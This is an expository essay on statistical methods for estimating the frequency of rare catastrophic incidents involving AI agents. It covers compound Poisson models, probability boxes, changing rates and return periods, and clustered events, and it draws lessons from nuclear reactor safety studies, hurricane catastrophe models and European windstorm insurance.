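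All of these methods need somebody to have thought of the event. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the possibility that nobody has. They model total losses over a period t as a *compound Poisson process*, in which the number of events N(t) follows a Poisson process and each event has a random loss Z:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

At a rate of λ, the total has a mean of λt times the average of Z and a variance of λt times the average of Z². For the payment system over one year, the mean is 10 million dollars and the standard deviation is 100 million dollars. Unlike SaferAI's simulation, the formula includes event variability even when the rate is known exactly.

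Analysts can sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. If the three groups are independent Poisson processes, the total rate is the sum of their rates, so an estimate that leaves out a group is too low. In a catastrophe model of an invented country, payment errors cost an average of 8 million dollars a year, faulty updates 18 million and provider failures 10 million. If payment errors were the only one of these that had ever happened, an analyst who relied on experience alone would put the average annual loss at 8 million instead of 36 million. Even the 36 million leaves out losses from events that the modellers didn't imagine.

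Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to keep writing detailed stories of catastrophes while a separate group of insurance underwriters assigns probabilities and losses to them. This would gradually reduce the number of events that nobody has imagined. The proposal is modelled on a US programme in which insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb in the centre of Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over the city to the north-east. The programme is only a partial precedent because insurers estimate their losses in that scenario but not the probability of the attack, which is harder to estimate.

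They argue that the process would also restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters would have to give an implausible story a low weight. It might, but many people often find a story more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Stories can also overlap, so adding up the probabilities of two versions of one catastrophe counts some of the risk twice. Keeping the people who write the stories separate from the underwriters should help with the persuasive effect of detail, but somebody would still have to check for overlap.

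### What the modellers disagree about

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes weaknesses in these proposals, although its authors include people behind three of them. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues write is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. The number of pairs that could be related grows from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten, so measuring the relationships soon becomes as hard as estimating the parameters.

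This makes it unclear how finely to divide a chain. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test result or a past incident, and they show where a defence would help most. But the participants doubted that the available data justified much detail, and the formula for correlated errors supports their doubt. If ten steps are each uncertain by a factor of three and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3,500. Dividing a step is worthwhile only if experts know the pieces considerably better than the whole.

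Any set of scenarios leaves some out, and the workshop report suggests that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on the total risk. Such a bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe enough. The estimate may not even be a lower bound, because the experts could have overestimated the risk from the scenarios that are included.

The participants also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of them, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to such technical questions. Language models can produce many estimates at little cost, but using them to estimate the dangers of language models is somewhat circular. Nobody can check the estimates against outcomes in the usual way, because the risk models are meant to prevent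 the events that would test them. Controlled trials could check individual steps in a risk model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a set task.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers of the most capable models to model the paths to harm and estimate its probability and severity. It names four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must use "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define that term, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find no stable scientific consensus for developers to follow. The code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without giving a frequency or any bounds on one.

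### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to make of very small probabilities, such as the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. Any such figure comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

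P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. The argument has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, and in that case the best remaining guess is one in 1,000. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 times the argument's own figure. More than 90 percent of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the engineers then improve the system until the argument gives one in a billion, the total hardly falls, because the second term is still there. A second, independent argument would do much more. If each had a 1 percent chance of being unsound, both would fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the total would drop to about 1.1 in a million.

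Careful people do make mistakes of this kind. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The hardest term to estimate in the formula is P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe given that the best argument about it is wrong. Nobody has a good way to estimate it, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is physically absurd could set this term to one in a billion, which would make the correction negligible. The formula is still useful for showing the limits of what an argument can prove. An analyst who claims a one-in-a-billion risk is also claiming to be almost certain of the argument, or to have other good reasons to think the event very unlikely.

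The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the four steps miss important ways to shut down the payment system, and that the true rate in that case would be 0.1 a year. The estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.019, and this increase is smaller than the uncertainty the estimate already had.

Because of this problem, regulators often don't rely on probabilities alone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, and found that all five combine estimated probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that such guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings even the developers don't understand.

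### Bounds without weights

The calculation above needs a probability that the argument is sound, just as the mild, middle and bad worlds needed weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent. Some analysts think such weights are made up. They can use a *probability box* instead, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the whole curve and doesn't say where between them the truth is likely to be. The three worlds give this box:

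| Loss at least (dollars) | Lowest yearly chance | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 22% | 63% |
| 100 million | 2.0% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 2.8% |

These bounds are sometimes enough for a decision. If each severe incident costs 10 million dollars, the expected loss is between 2.5 and 10 million a year, so the safeguard from the earlier example is worth buying for 1 million anywhere within the bounds. If it costs 6 million, the bounds don't determine whether it is worth buying. The expected payout on the insurer's 10-million-dollar policy could be anywhere from 2.2 to 6.3 million.

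A probability box can also leave out the assumption of independence. If two events have probabilities a and b, and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that both happen lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Suppose the experts know only that the average attacker has a 10 percent chance at each of the last three steps. The chance of passing all three could then be anything from zero to 10 percent, and the rate of shutdowns anything from zero to one a year. These ranges assume nothing beyond what the experts know, but they are so wide that they are nearly useless. Murray and colleagues noted that such methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly but can require a lot of computation. A box also covers only the worlds or steps that the analyst has listed.

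### Fifty years of nuclear estimates

Nuclear power has the longest record for checking estimates made by decomposition. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated the risk of accidents at American reactors. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of *event trees* and *fault trees* for complex systems. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failed system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could have caused the failure.

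The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated the error bounds. The data were often poor, and the treatment of shared causes was particularly weak. Where the analysts suspected that two failures were related, they sometimes took a value midway, on a logarithmic scale, between complete independence and complete dependence. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 times, the chance that both fail is one in a million if they are independent and one in 1,000 if they are completely dependent, so the midway value is about one in 32,000. A shared cause of this kind had arisen a few months before the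 study appeared, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

A reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, about six months after the Lewis report. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The Reactor Safety Study's best estimate implied a 2.5 percent chance of at least one core melt in that time, and its upper bound implied a 14 percent chance. The study was a better guide to how a reactor might fail than to how often. It had identified small leaks and operator errors, which combined to cause this accident, as important sources of risk.

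The worldwide record now covers about 20,000 reactor-years, over which the study's best estimate implies one core melt. Major core melts have occurred at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted after one tsunami.

| What counts as an event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the study's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
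| A major accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| A melted reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The last figure makes the estimate look worse than it should, because it treats the three Fukushima reactors as independent. If we count accidents instead of reactors, the observed rate is three times the best estimate but still below the upper bound. But some fuel also melted in smaller accidents, including one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding just those three raises the observed rate to the upper bound.

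The test isn't entirely fair, because the study examined two American reactors in detail and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one major core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's best estimate implies a 22 percent chance of at least one in that time. Operators and regulators also changed a great deal after 1979, so later years don't test the estimate for the plants of 1975. The best estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to six, which is reasonably good for an event that had hardly ever happened. The record lends some support to Lewis's criticism of the study's bounds but can't settle it.

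The accident record can't show whether insurers had accurately priced the risk of serious nuclear accidents by the 1970s, although some accounts credit them with doing so. One core melt in 500 reactor-years gives an exact 95 percent interval from about one in 20,000 to one in 90 per reactor-year, so premiums based on almost any rate in that range would look accurate afterwards. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited insurers' losses. Private insurers covered only the first layer of claims from the public, originally 60 million dollars, and the government covered the next 500 million. A premium for the first layer contains little information about the chance of a disaster that would exceed it. The insurers also kept part of each premium in a reserve and refunded it about ten years later if claims had been low, so their initial price didn't need to be right. They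 had data on small, frequent claims and may well have priced those accurately.

The Reactor Safety Study also drew on knowledge of how the pumps and valves were connected and at least some records of how often they broke. Nobody has a comparable plan of how an AI agent works, and attackers deliberately look for the weakest step.

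## What becomes of a return period when the rate is changing?

A reactor built in 1975 could run for decades in much the same form, so it made sense to give it a single accident rate. Firms replace their AI agents far more often and keep giving them more work, so the incident rate changes too quickly for "return period" to have a clear meaning.

### Definitions that stop agreeing

People use the term for one divided by the yearly rate, for the average wait until the next event, and for the span in which the expected number of events is one. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, discuss versions of all of these in hydrology, the study of water. Let Λ(t) be the expected number of events between now and time t, so that the chance of no event by then is e^(−Λ(t)). The definitions are

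inverse rate: T = 1/λ, where λ is the current yearly rate

average wait: T = ∫ e^(−Λ(t)) dt, taken over all future time

one-event span: the T for which Λ(T) = 1

At a constant rate, Λ(t) is λt, and each formula gives 1/λ.

Suppose the rate of billion-dollar incidents in the invented country is 0.01 a year for next year. There are four possible futures after that: the rate could stay constant, double every year, double every year until it reaches 0.08 in the fourth year and then stay there, or halve every year.

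| | Constant | Doubles every year | Doubles, then stays at 0.08 | Halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of next year's rate | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 5.8 years | 14.6 years | infinite |
| One-event span | 100 years | 6.6 years | 14.6 years | none |
| Chance of an event within three years | 3.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 1.7% |

If the rate doubles every year, a "100-year" incident arrives after about six years on average. If the rate halves every year, the expected number of incidents in all future time is 0.02. The incident then has a 98 percent chance of never happening, so the average wait is infinite.

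The average wait also depends on what happens long after a decision has stopped mattering. Rootzén and Katz give the example of a hypothetical dike 11.5 metres high, where floods grow slightly larger each year. The average wait until water comes over the top is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, but the risk up to 2064 is the same in both cases. A drawback of the one-event span is that the chance of at least one event within it is always about 63 percent, which Rootzén and Katz consider completely unacceptable for a catastrophe.

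### Risk over a design life

They propose stating which years matter and the probability of at least one event during those years. For the dike, this gives "a 5 percent chance of a flood above 11.5 metres between 2015 and 2064". If λ₁ to λₙ are the rates in each year of the design life, then

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

An engineer can choose an acceptable probability of flooding over the dike's lifetime and solve for the height that achieves it, which Rootzén and Katz call the *Design Life Level*. To limit the chance of flooding over the 50 years to 5 percent, an engineer who assumed that the climate of 2015 would continue would build the dike only 10.9 metres high. With the trend, the chance would be about 6.5 percent. A variant of the method limits the risk in the worst single year, and keeping that risk below one in 1,000 requires a height of 12 metres.

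The last row of the table above shows a design-life risk. This risk is the same for the two futures with doubling because they differ only after the third year. For AI, a suitable design life might be the length of an insurance contract or the time a firm expects to use a system.

This measure is well defined when rates change, but the analyst still has to supply the rate for every year. For winter rainfall in the Australian town of Manjimup, Rootzén and Katz estimated the daily total that has a 5 percent chance of being exceeded at least once between 2011 and 2060. Assuming a straight-line trend, they got 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. A curved trend can look almost identical to a straight one in past data but give quite different projections.

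### Two incidents and a growing fleet

The earlier estimates for the invented country assumed that agents worked a steady 5 million hours a year. Suppose instead that the hours doubled every year, from 1 million to 2, 4 and 8 million, and will reach 16 million next year. The two severe incidents then came from 15 million hours, or 0.133 per million hours. If the agents stay equally safe per hour, the expected number next year is

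16 × 2/15 ≈ 2.1

A constant yearly rate would give 0.5, less than a quarter of that.

The exact interval for the expected number of incidents during the record is still 0.242 to 7.22. Dividing by 15 and multiplying by 16 gives 0.26 to 7.7 incidents next year. The upper limit is still about 30 times the lower one, because allowing for exposure multiplies both limits by the same factor. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of at least one severe incident next year rises from 43 to 84 percent.

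The risk per hour may be changing too. Suppose it is multiplied by g each year, so the yearly rate grows by a factor of h = 2g. The best estimate for next year is then

2h⁴ / (1 + h + h² + h³)

The dates of the incidents provide a little evidence about g. Suppose one happened in the third year and the other in the fourth.

| Risk per hour, each year | Expected incidents next year | 95% interval | Chance that two incidents fall in these years |
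|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.5 | 0.06 to 1.8 | 12.5% |
| Stays the same | 2.1 | 0.26 to 7.7 | 28% |
| Rises by half | 4.1 | 0.49 to 15 | 30% |
| Doubles | 6.0 | 0.73 to 22 | 28% |

If the risk per hour halves while the hours double, the yearly rate is constant and the estimate is 0.5 again. The other rows give estimates four to twelve times as high, and the dates give little basis for choosing between them. Across the table, next year's expected number could be anywhere from 0.06 to 22, a factor of about 360. An exact 95 percent interval for g, calculated from the dates alone, runs from 0.26 to about 40. The record is therefore compatible with agents becoming anywhere from almost four times safer to about 40 times more dangerous every year.

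### Is a trend worth estimating?

Hydrologists call a process *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same over time, and they disagree about when to give up that assumption. In 2008 a group of water and climate scientists argued that planners should no longer assume stationarity by default, because warming was changing rainfall and river flow, and the changes projected within the lifetime of new dams and canals would go beyond anything in the historical record. They acknowledged that attempts to detect a change in the worldwide frequency of floods had been inconclusive.

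The UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* reports that British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all still assumed stationarity, with mean sea level the only routine exception. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates may be biased.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) replied in *Stationarity is undead* that a model with a trend may predict extremes no more accurately than one without when nobody knows the mechanism behind the change. They had reworked three published examples from American rivers, adding the uncertainty that comes from choosing a form for the trend. The analyst also has to assume that the fitted trend will last for the whole design life. When the mechanism is unknown, they would keep a stationary model and calculate its uncertainty in a way that allows for long runs of wet or dry years.

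A rough calculation shows what is at stake. An estimate that ignores a trend describes the middle of the record, so it is biased for next year. Estimating the trend removes this bias but adds the sampling error of the slope, and the forecast improves only if the true slope is larger than its own standard error. For N events spread over n years, the yearly growth b (on a logarithmic scale) has to satisfy

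b > √(12 / (N(n² − 1)))

With 20 events in 40 years, estimating the trend helps if the rate grows by at least 2 percent a year. With 200 events in four years, the rate has to grow by about 6.5 percent a year. With two events in four years, it has to grow by about 88 percent a year, although the formula is only a crude guide for so few events.

The doubling of hours in the invented country just exceeds that threshold, but firms can count the hours instead of estimating the change from incidents. *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) distinguishes between known and unknown changes in the causes of river flow. If hydrologists know how a cause has changed, such as the share of a river basin covered by towns, they should include the change in the model, which reduces uncertainty. Otherwise, they should treat the unknown quantity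 as random. This seems a sensible way to settle much of the dispute, and it suggests treating hours of agent work as a known trend and risk per hour as random.

### Hurricane rates after Katrina

Insurers tried using changing rates after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, which cost them more than 80 billion dollars. In 2006 the modelling firms RMS, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT introduced "near-term" models, which used hurricane rates estimated for the next five years instead of the average since 1900. Karen Clark, AIR's founder and former head, reviewed these models in the newsletter Risk Management (2009). AIR first raised its expected yearly losses by 40 percent, based on a forecast of sea temperatures. In 2007 it dropped the forecast and reduced the increase to 16 percent. EQECAT's increase was 35 to 37 percent.

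Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat explain in *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* why the firm RMS asked experts to estimate hurricane rates. Atlantic hurricanes had been more active since 1995, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Only about 180 hurricanes had struck the United States since 1900, too few to measure a recent change. In October 2005, RMS brought together four hurricane scientists, who expected about 20 percent more weak hurricanes and 35 percent more major ones (Category 3 or above) to come ashore over the next five years.

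*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a newspaper investigation, gives a less orderly picture of the meeting. The four scientists gave different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the estimated rate of major hurricanes reaching the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, a somewhat larger increase than in RMS's own paper. Jim Elsner, one of the four, recalled, "We were just winging it." According to Digital Insurance's *RMS Reacts to Charges of Faulty Cat Models*, RMS answered similar criticism by saying that all four, including Elsner, had approved the outcome.

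Later panels also supported the higher rate, but their agreement was weak evidence that the experts knew the true rate. PropertyCasualty360's *U.S. Hurricane Risk Still Seen Above Normal* (2006) reports that seven scientists expected nearly the same activity as the first four had. In a reply to critics, RMS noted that three yearly projections had scarcely changed, even though the models and the scientists had. In 2008 another panel ranked 39 models for RMS, and the estimated rate of major hurricanes fell from 0.9 to 0.8. Roger Pielke, an environmental scientist on that panel, later ranked the models with random numbers and got nearly the same answer. The result therefore seems to have depended mainly on which models RMS had put on the list.

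Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* compares insured losses for 2006 to 2010 with the models' predictions, using $10 billion a year as the long-term average. The number of hurricanes in the table comes from St. John, and the long-term average for that number comes from Clark.

| 2006 to 2010 | Long-term average | Near-term models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
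| Hurricanes reaching the United States | 8.5 | at least 11 (RMS) | 4 |
| Insured losses (dollars) | 50 billion | 60 to 68 billion | 15.2 billion |

The long-term average was too high for these years as well. If hurricanes follow a Poisson process, the chance of four or fewer is 7.4 percent at the long-term rate and 1.5 percent at RMS's rate. A count of exactly four is 4.3 times as likely at the long-term rate. Someone who had considered the two rates equally plausible would now give the long-term rate a probability of 81 percent, but someone who had been 90 percent sure of RMS's rate would still give it about 67 percent. It would take about 84 years of data to distinguish 1.7 hurricanes a year from 2.2 with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

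The losses are weaker evidence than the count, because one storm can account for most of them. Katrina cost insurers about 40 billion dollars. Another storm as costly as Katrina in those five years would have brought the total to 55 billion, not far below the predictions.

The modelling firms defended themselves in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). David Smith of EQECAT said that losses had averaged only 3 billion dollars a year since 2006 but 15 billion since 2004. However, the storms of 2004 and 2005 prompted the new rates, so they can't also be used to test them. RMS said that its model estimated an average over many five-year periods, not the number of hurricanes in any one of them. That is fair, but two bad seasons are even weaker evidence for a higher rate than five quiet years are against one. AIR Worldwide later wrote that even ten years were not enough for absolute conclusions.

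The rates had large effects long before anyone could test them. According to St. John, RMS's change left insurers $82 billion short of what they needed, and they spent the next five years raising prices and cancelling policies to try to fill the gap. Insurers quickly adopted the higher rate, but a broker said many ignored the reduction that followed the 2008 panel.

RMS (2017) announced that its five-year rate had fallen below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1 percent for all hurricanes and 6 percent for major ones. Harvey and Irma struck the United States as major hurricanes within months of the announcement. Two storms are too few to show that such a small adjustment was wrong, but they do show that a bad year can occur even when the estimated rate is low.

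In *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, Pielke (2011) advised insurers to start from the historical record, treat any departure from it as a hedge, and state their reasons openly. He accepted that the climate could change in ways not seen in the record, so the real uncertainty may be greater than past variation suggests. His advice suits hurricanes, where the record covers more than a century, but AI agents have no long-term average to start from.

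### How fast AI use and risk change

Trout and colleagues' index of AI use doubled roughly every six months from 2023 to 2025. The risk per use has also changed quickly in the few places where anyone has measured it. Waymo's reported crashes per mile halved roughly every 11 months between 2023 and 2026, and the share of undesirable answers in OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations fell by more than four fifths within 2025. Both companies were working hard on these failures, so other risks may not have fallen as much.

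For agents, the risk per hour could rise even if each new model makes fewer mistakes, because more capable agents can do work that firms would not have given to earlier ones. An hour spent moving money is more dangerous than an hour spent drafting emails, but both add the same amount to a count of hours.

A rare rate takes much longer to estimate than AI use takes to double. At 0.5 incidents a year, collecting 96 incidents would take 192 years. If AI use kept doubling every six months, it would double 384 times in that period, which is impossible.

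Growing exposure can shorten the wait. If the hours in the invented country kept doubling every year and the risk per hour stayed at 0.133 per million, the total would reach 96 incidents in about five and a half more years. But firms would probably have replaced their agents many times by then, so the estimate would be an average over several generations, most of them no longer in use. Separating the generations leaves very little data for each. If firms replace their agents every six months and the rate is 0.5 a year, a generation has a 78 percent chance of causing no severe incident before it is replaced. For a generation with no incidents, the rule of three would give an upper bound of six a year, 12 times the true rate.

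### Using a record that goes out of date

Analysts can give old data less weight. Suppose each year's incidents and hours count half as much as those of the following year. The weights 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never add up to more than two years, however long the record becomes. At a constant rate of 0.5 incidents a year, the analyst therefore has the equivalent of about one incident to work with. The interval stays wide, as it should if old data are misleading, but a weighted average of past rates will always lag behind a steady trend. Two incidents are also too few to tell whether the weights should fall by half each year or by a tenth.

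This discounting has little effect in the invented country. More than half of the hours came in the latest year, so recent data already dominate the estimate per hour. If one incident happened in each of the last two years, halving the weights raises next year's estimate only from 2.1 to 2.3.

A *change-point model* assumes instead that the rate was constant until some date and then jumped. Abraham and colleagues found such a jump in the deepfake record, but they had 296 incidents. If there are only two incidents and the rate is constant, there is a 50% chance that both fall in the same half of the record, so an apparent jump is almost no evidence that the rate changed. The model is more useful when the analyst already knows when the rate might have changed, such as when a new AI model was released or a new reporting rule took effect.

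Even a well-estimated change point does not indicate when the next one will occur. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a toy model in which harm stays at zero until some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, crosses a threshold, and then jumps. The paper has no data on real systems, so it doesn't show whether AI risk behaves like this. If it does, several years without harm would look the same whether the threshold was far away or the next release would cross it.

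A third approach is to make the forecast conditional on a generation of models. For example, an analyst could write: "If firms use the current agents for 16 million hours next year, and these agents are as safe per hour as those in the record, the chance of at least one severe incident is 84 percent." A reader who expects 30 million hours can recalculate the figure.

For later generations, the analyst can treat changes in the risk per hour as random. Suppose each new generation multiplies that risk by a factor with a 90 percent range from one half to two. If these changes are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range after k generations is a factor of 2^√k in either direction. This is a factor of four after four generations and eight after nine, before adding the uncertainty from having only two incidents. The old record therefore remains useful for the next release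 but is less informative about each later one.

The generation-based forecast seems the best of these methods because it separates the hours, which firms can measure, from the risk per hour, which they mostly can't. Its weak point is the assumed range for each new generation. Analysts might base that range on systems with a lot of exposure, such as driverless cars, but agents may change more from one release to the next. Rootzén and Katz recommend updating the risk regularly and planning for later changes to a structure. An insurer can do this more easily than a dike builder, by selling short contracts and repricing when a firm changes its agents.

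## What if incidents share a cause or trigger one another?

The estimates for the invented country have treated its two severe incidents as independent. Suppose investigators find that the same faulty component, which two firms had built into their agents, caused both. Then in four years the country had one *cluster*, a group of events that share a cause or trigger one another.

For a single event, the exact 95 percent interval for the expected number is 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by four gives 0.006 to 1.4 clusters a year, or a return period of about 0.7 to 158 years, compared with 0.55 to 16.5 years for two independent incidents. Learning that the two incidents belong to one cluster makes the rate less certain because they count as one piece of evidence instead of two.

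Each cluster also does more harm than a single incident. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of at least one severe incident next year falls from 43 to 28 percent, but if clusters always contain two incidents, any year with one severe incident will have at least two. A single cluster is also too little evidence to tell how large the next one might be, and it could include 50 incidents if 50 firms now use the component.

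### Three sources of clustering

Three quite different mechanisms can cause overdispersion, a variance in the yearly count that is larger than the mean.

The rate may vary from year to year. In a year when many criminals are trying to hijack agents, many firms will have incidents even though none of the incidents causes another. Suppose the usual rate λ is multiplied each year by a new random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of τ. If the factor follows a gamma distribution, the yearly count N follows a negative binomial distribution, with

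Var(N) = λ + τλ²

P(N = 0) = (1 + τλ)^(−1/τ)

Each year gets its own factor, so a bad year doesn't make the next year more likely to be bad, whereas it would if the rate were constant but unknown.

Incidents may also share a cause. Nuclear engineers have used the *beta-factor model* for this since the 1970s. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the identical components at once. Suppose n firms use copies of one agent and each has r incidents a year. Then single incidents occur at a rate of n(1 − β)r, and events that hit every firm occur at a rate of βr. The variance of the total count divided by its mean is

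1 + β(n − 1)

Finally, one incident may trigger others, as when an attacker uses passwords stolen from one firm to break into the next. Seismologists describe aftershocks with a *Hawkes process*, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = λ₀ + the sum of αe^(−δ(t − tᵢ)) over all earlier events, where tᵢ is the time of event i

Here λ₀ is the background rate, α is the jump in the rate after each event, and δ is the rate at which that jump fades. Each event directly triggers η = α/δ others on average. Those can trigger more, so the average cluster contains 1/(1 − η) events. Over a long period, the variance of the number of events is 1/(1 − η)² times the mean. If η is above one, a cluster can grow without end.

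The table shows what each mechanism would mean for a country that averages 0.5 severe incidents a year. In the last three rows, the variance is twice the mean.

| Mechanism | No incidents in a year | Two or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents | 61% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Varying rate (τ = 2) | 71% | 12% | 1.0% |
| Shared cause, always two at a time | 78% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Triggering (η = 0.29, clusters end within the year) | 70% | 11% | 1.0% |

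The rows for a varying rate and for triggering are almost identical, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from yearly counts alone, even with centuries of data. The variance is also a poor summary of the danger. Suppose 100 firms use the same agent, the country still averages 0.5 incidents a year, and only 1 percent of each firm's incidents come from a shared cause. The variance is again twice the mean, but the first three columns of figures would look the same as for independent incidents, because all of the extra variance comes from an event that hits all 100 firms about once every 20,000 years.

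Other kinds of evidence are more useful, and they also suggest what would prevent the next cluster.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Varying rate | Incidents are spread through the bad years, and something measurable explains those years | Forecasts of bad years |
| Shared cause | Investigators trace incidents to one component, and firms without it escape | Replacing the component, or using several different ones |
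| Triggering | Incidents follow soon after each other, and later ones use something an earlier one left behind | Fast containment |

Incidents can also fall close together because the rate rises and falls within a few weeks, so timing is not conclusive. How the incidents happened is better evidence, and with few incidents it may be the only evidence. In the invented country, the variance of the yearly counts is twice the mean if both incidents fell in the same year and two thirds of the mean if they didn't. Even two independent incidents would fall in the same year a quarter of the time. A longer record can mislead too, because counts from a database that misses most incidents can look almost Poisson, as they did in the driverless-car record.

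### Storms that come in groups

European windstorms are a well-studied example of clustering in insurance. Zuba and Simic (2010), of the modelling firm AIR, cite Lothar and Martin, two storms that arrived 36 hours apart in December 1999 and together cost insurers more than 6 billion euros. Two of the three mechanisms seem to contribute. The rate of storms varies because in some winters the large-scale wind pattern steers one storm after another toward Europe. New storms can also form on the cold front trailing an earlier one, which is a kind of triggering.

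Windstorm counts moderately support clustering. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) reports that the number of German windstorms per year from 1999 to 2020 had a variance about twice its mean. A test rejected a Poisson distribution (p = 0.043), and another found no clear shift in the counts over the period. In *Modelling clustering of natural hazard phenomena* (2015), Khare, Bonazzi and colleagues found a variance 1.39 times the mean in counts of 135 of the most intense European storms from 1972 to 2010. They considered this strong evidence, but a Poisson process would produce a ratio that high about 5 percent of the time.

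The year 1990, when four very strong storms struck, is more persuasive evidence. In a Poisson model fitted to the record, a year whose fourth-strongest storm is as strong as 1990's has a return period of well over 5,000 years. When Khare and colleagues let the rate of the strongest storms vary from year to year, the return period fell to between 500 and 1,000 years. Some improvement was inevitable, because they chose the amount of variation to match a record that includes 1990. Still, it is hard to trust the Poisson model when it makes a year seen in a 39-year record so improbable.

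Clustering has surprisingly little effect on the largest loss in a year. Let ν be the expected yearly number of losses above some size. The chance of at least one such loss is

independent events: 1 − e^(−ν)

varying rate: 1 − (1 + τν)^(−1/τ)

With τ equal to 2 and ν equal to 0.01, the two formulas give a 0.995 and a 0.985 percent chance of at least one loss in a year. The gap is wider for more common losses. At a ν of 0.5, the chance falls from 39 to 29 percent, because clustering puts several losses into the same year without changing their average number, so fewer years have any.

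The year's total behaves differently. Its average stays the same, but if Z is the loss from one event, its variance rises to

λ × (average of Z²) + τ × λ² × (average of Z)²

The second term is the effect of clustering. Priestley, Dacre and colleagues measured this effect in 918 winters simulated by a climate model (*The role of serial European windstorm clustering for extreme seasonal losses*, 2018). They cut the winters into 72-hour periods and shuffled the periods 10,000 times, which kept every storm but broke up the clusters. At a return period of 200 years, the total loss in the original winters was 10 to 20 percent higher than in the shuffled ones, with a 95 percent interval from no difference to about 30 percent. For return periods below three years, the original totals were lower, because clustering also creates very quiet winters.

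A modest effect makes sense when one event can dominate a year's losses. In those simulations, the largest storm generally caused a quarter to a half of the winter's loss. The invented country's three-event catastrophe model has an even heavier tail. Setting τ to 2 in that model raises the standard deviation of the yearly total only from 117 to 128 million dollars, because most of the variation comes from the rare billion-dollar failure of a model provider. Clustering would matter more to an insurer with many policies that cover medium-sized losses.

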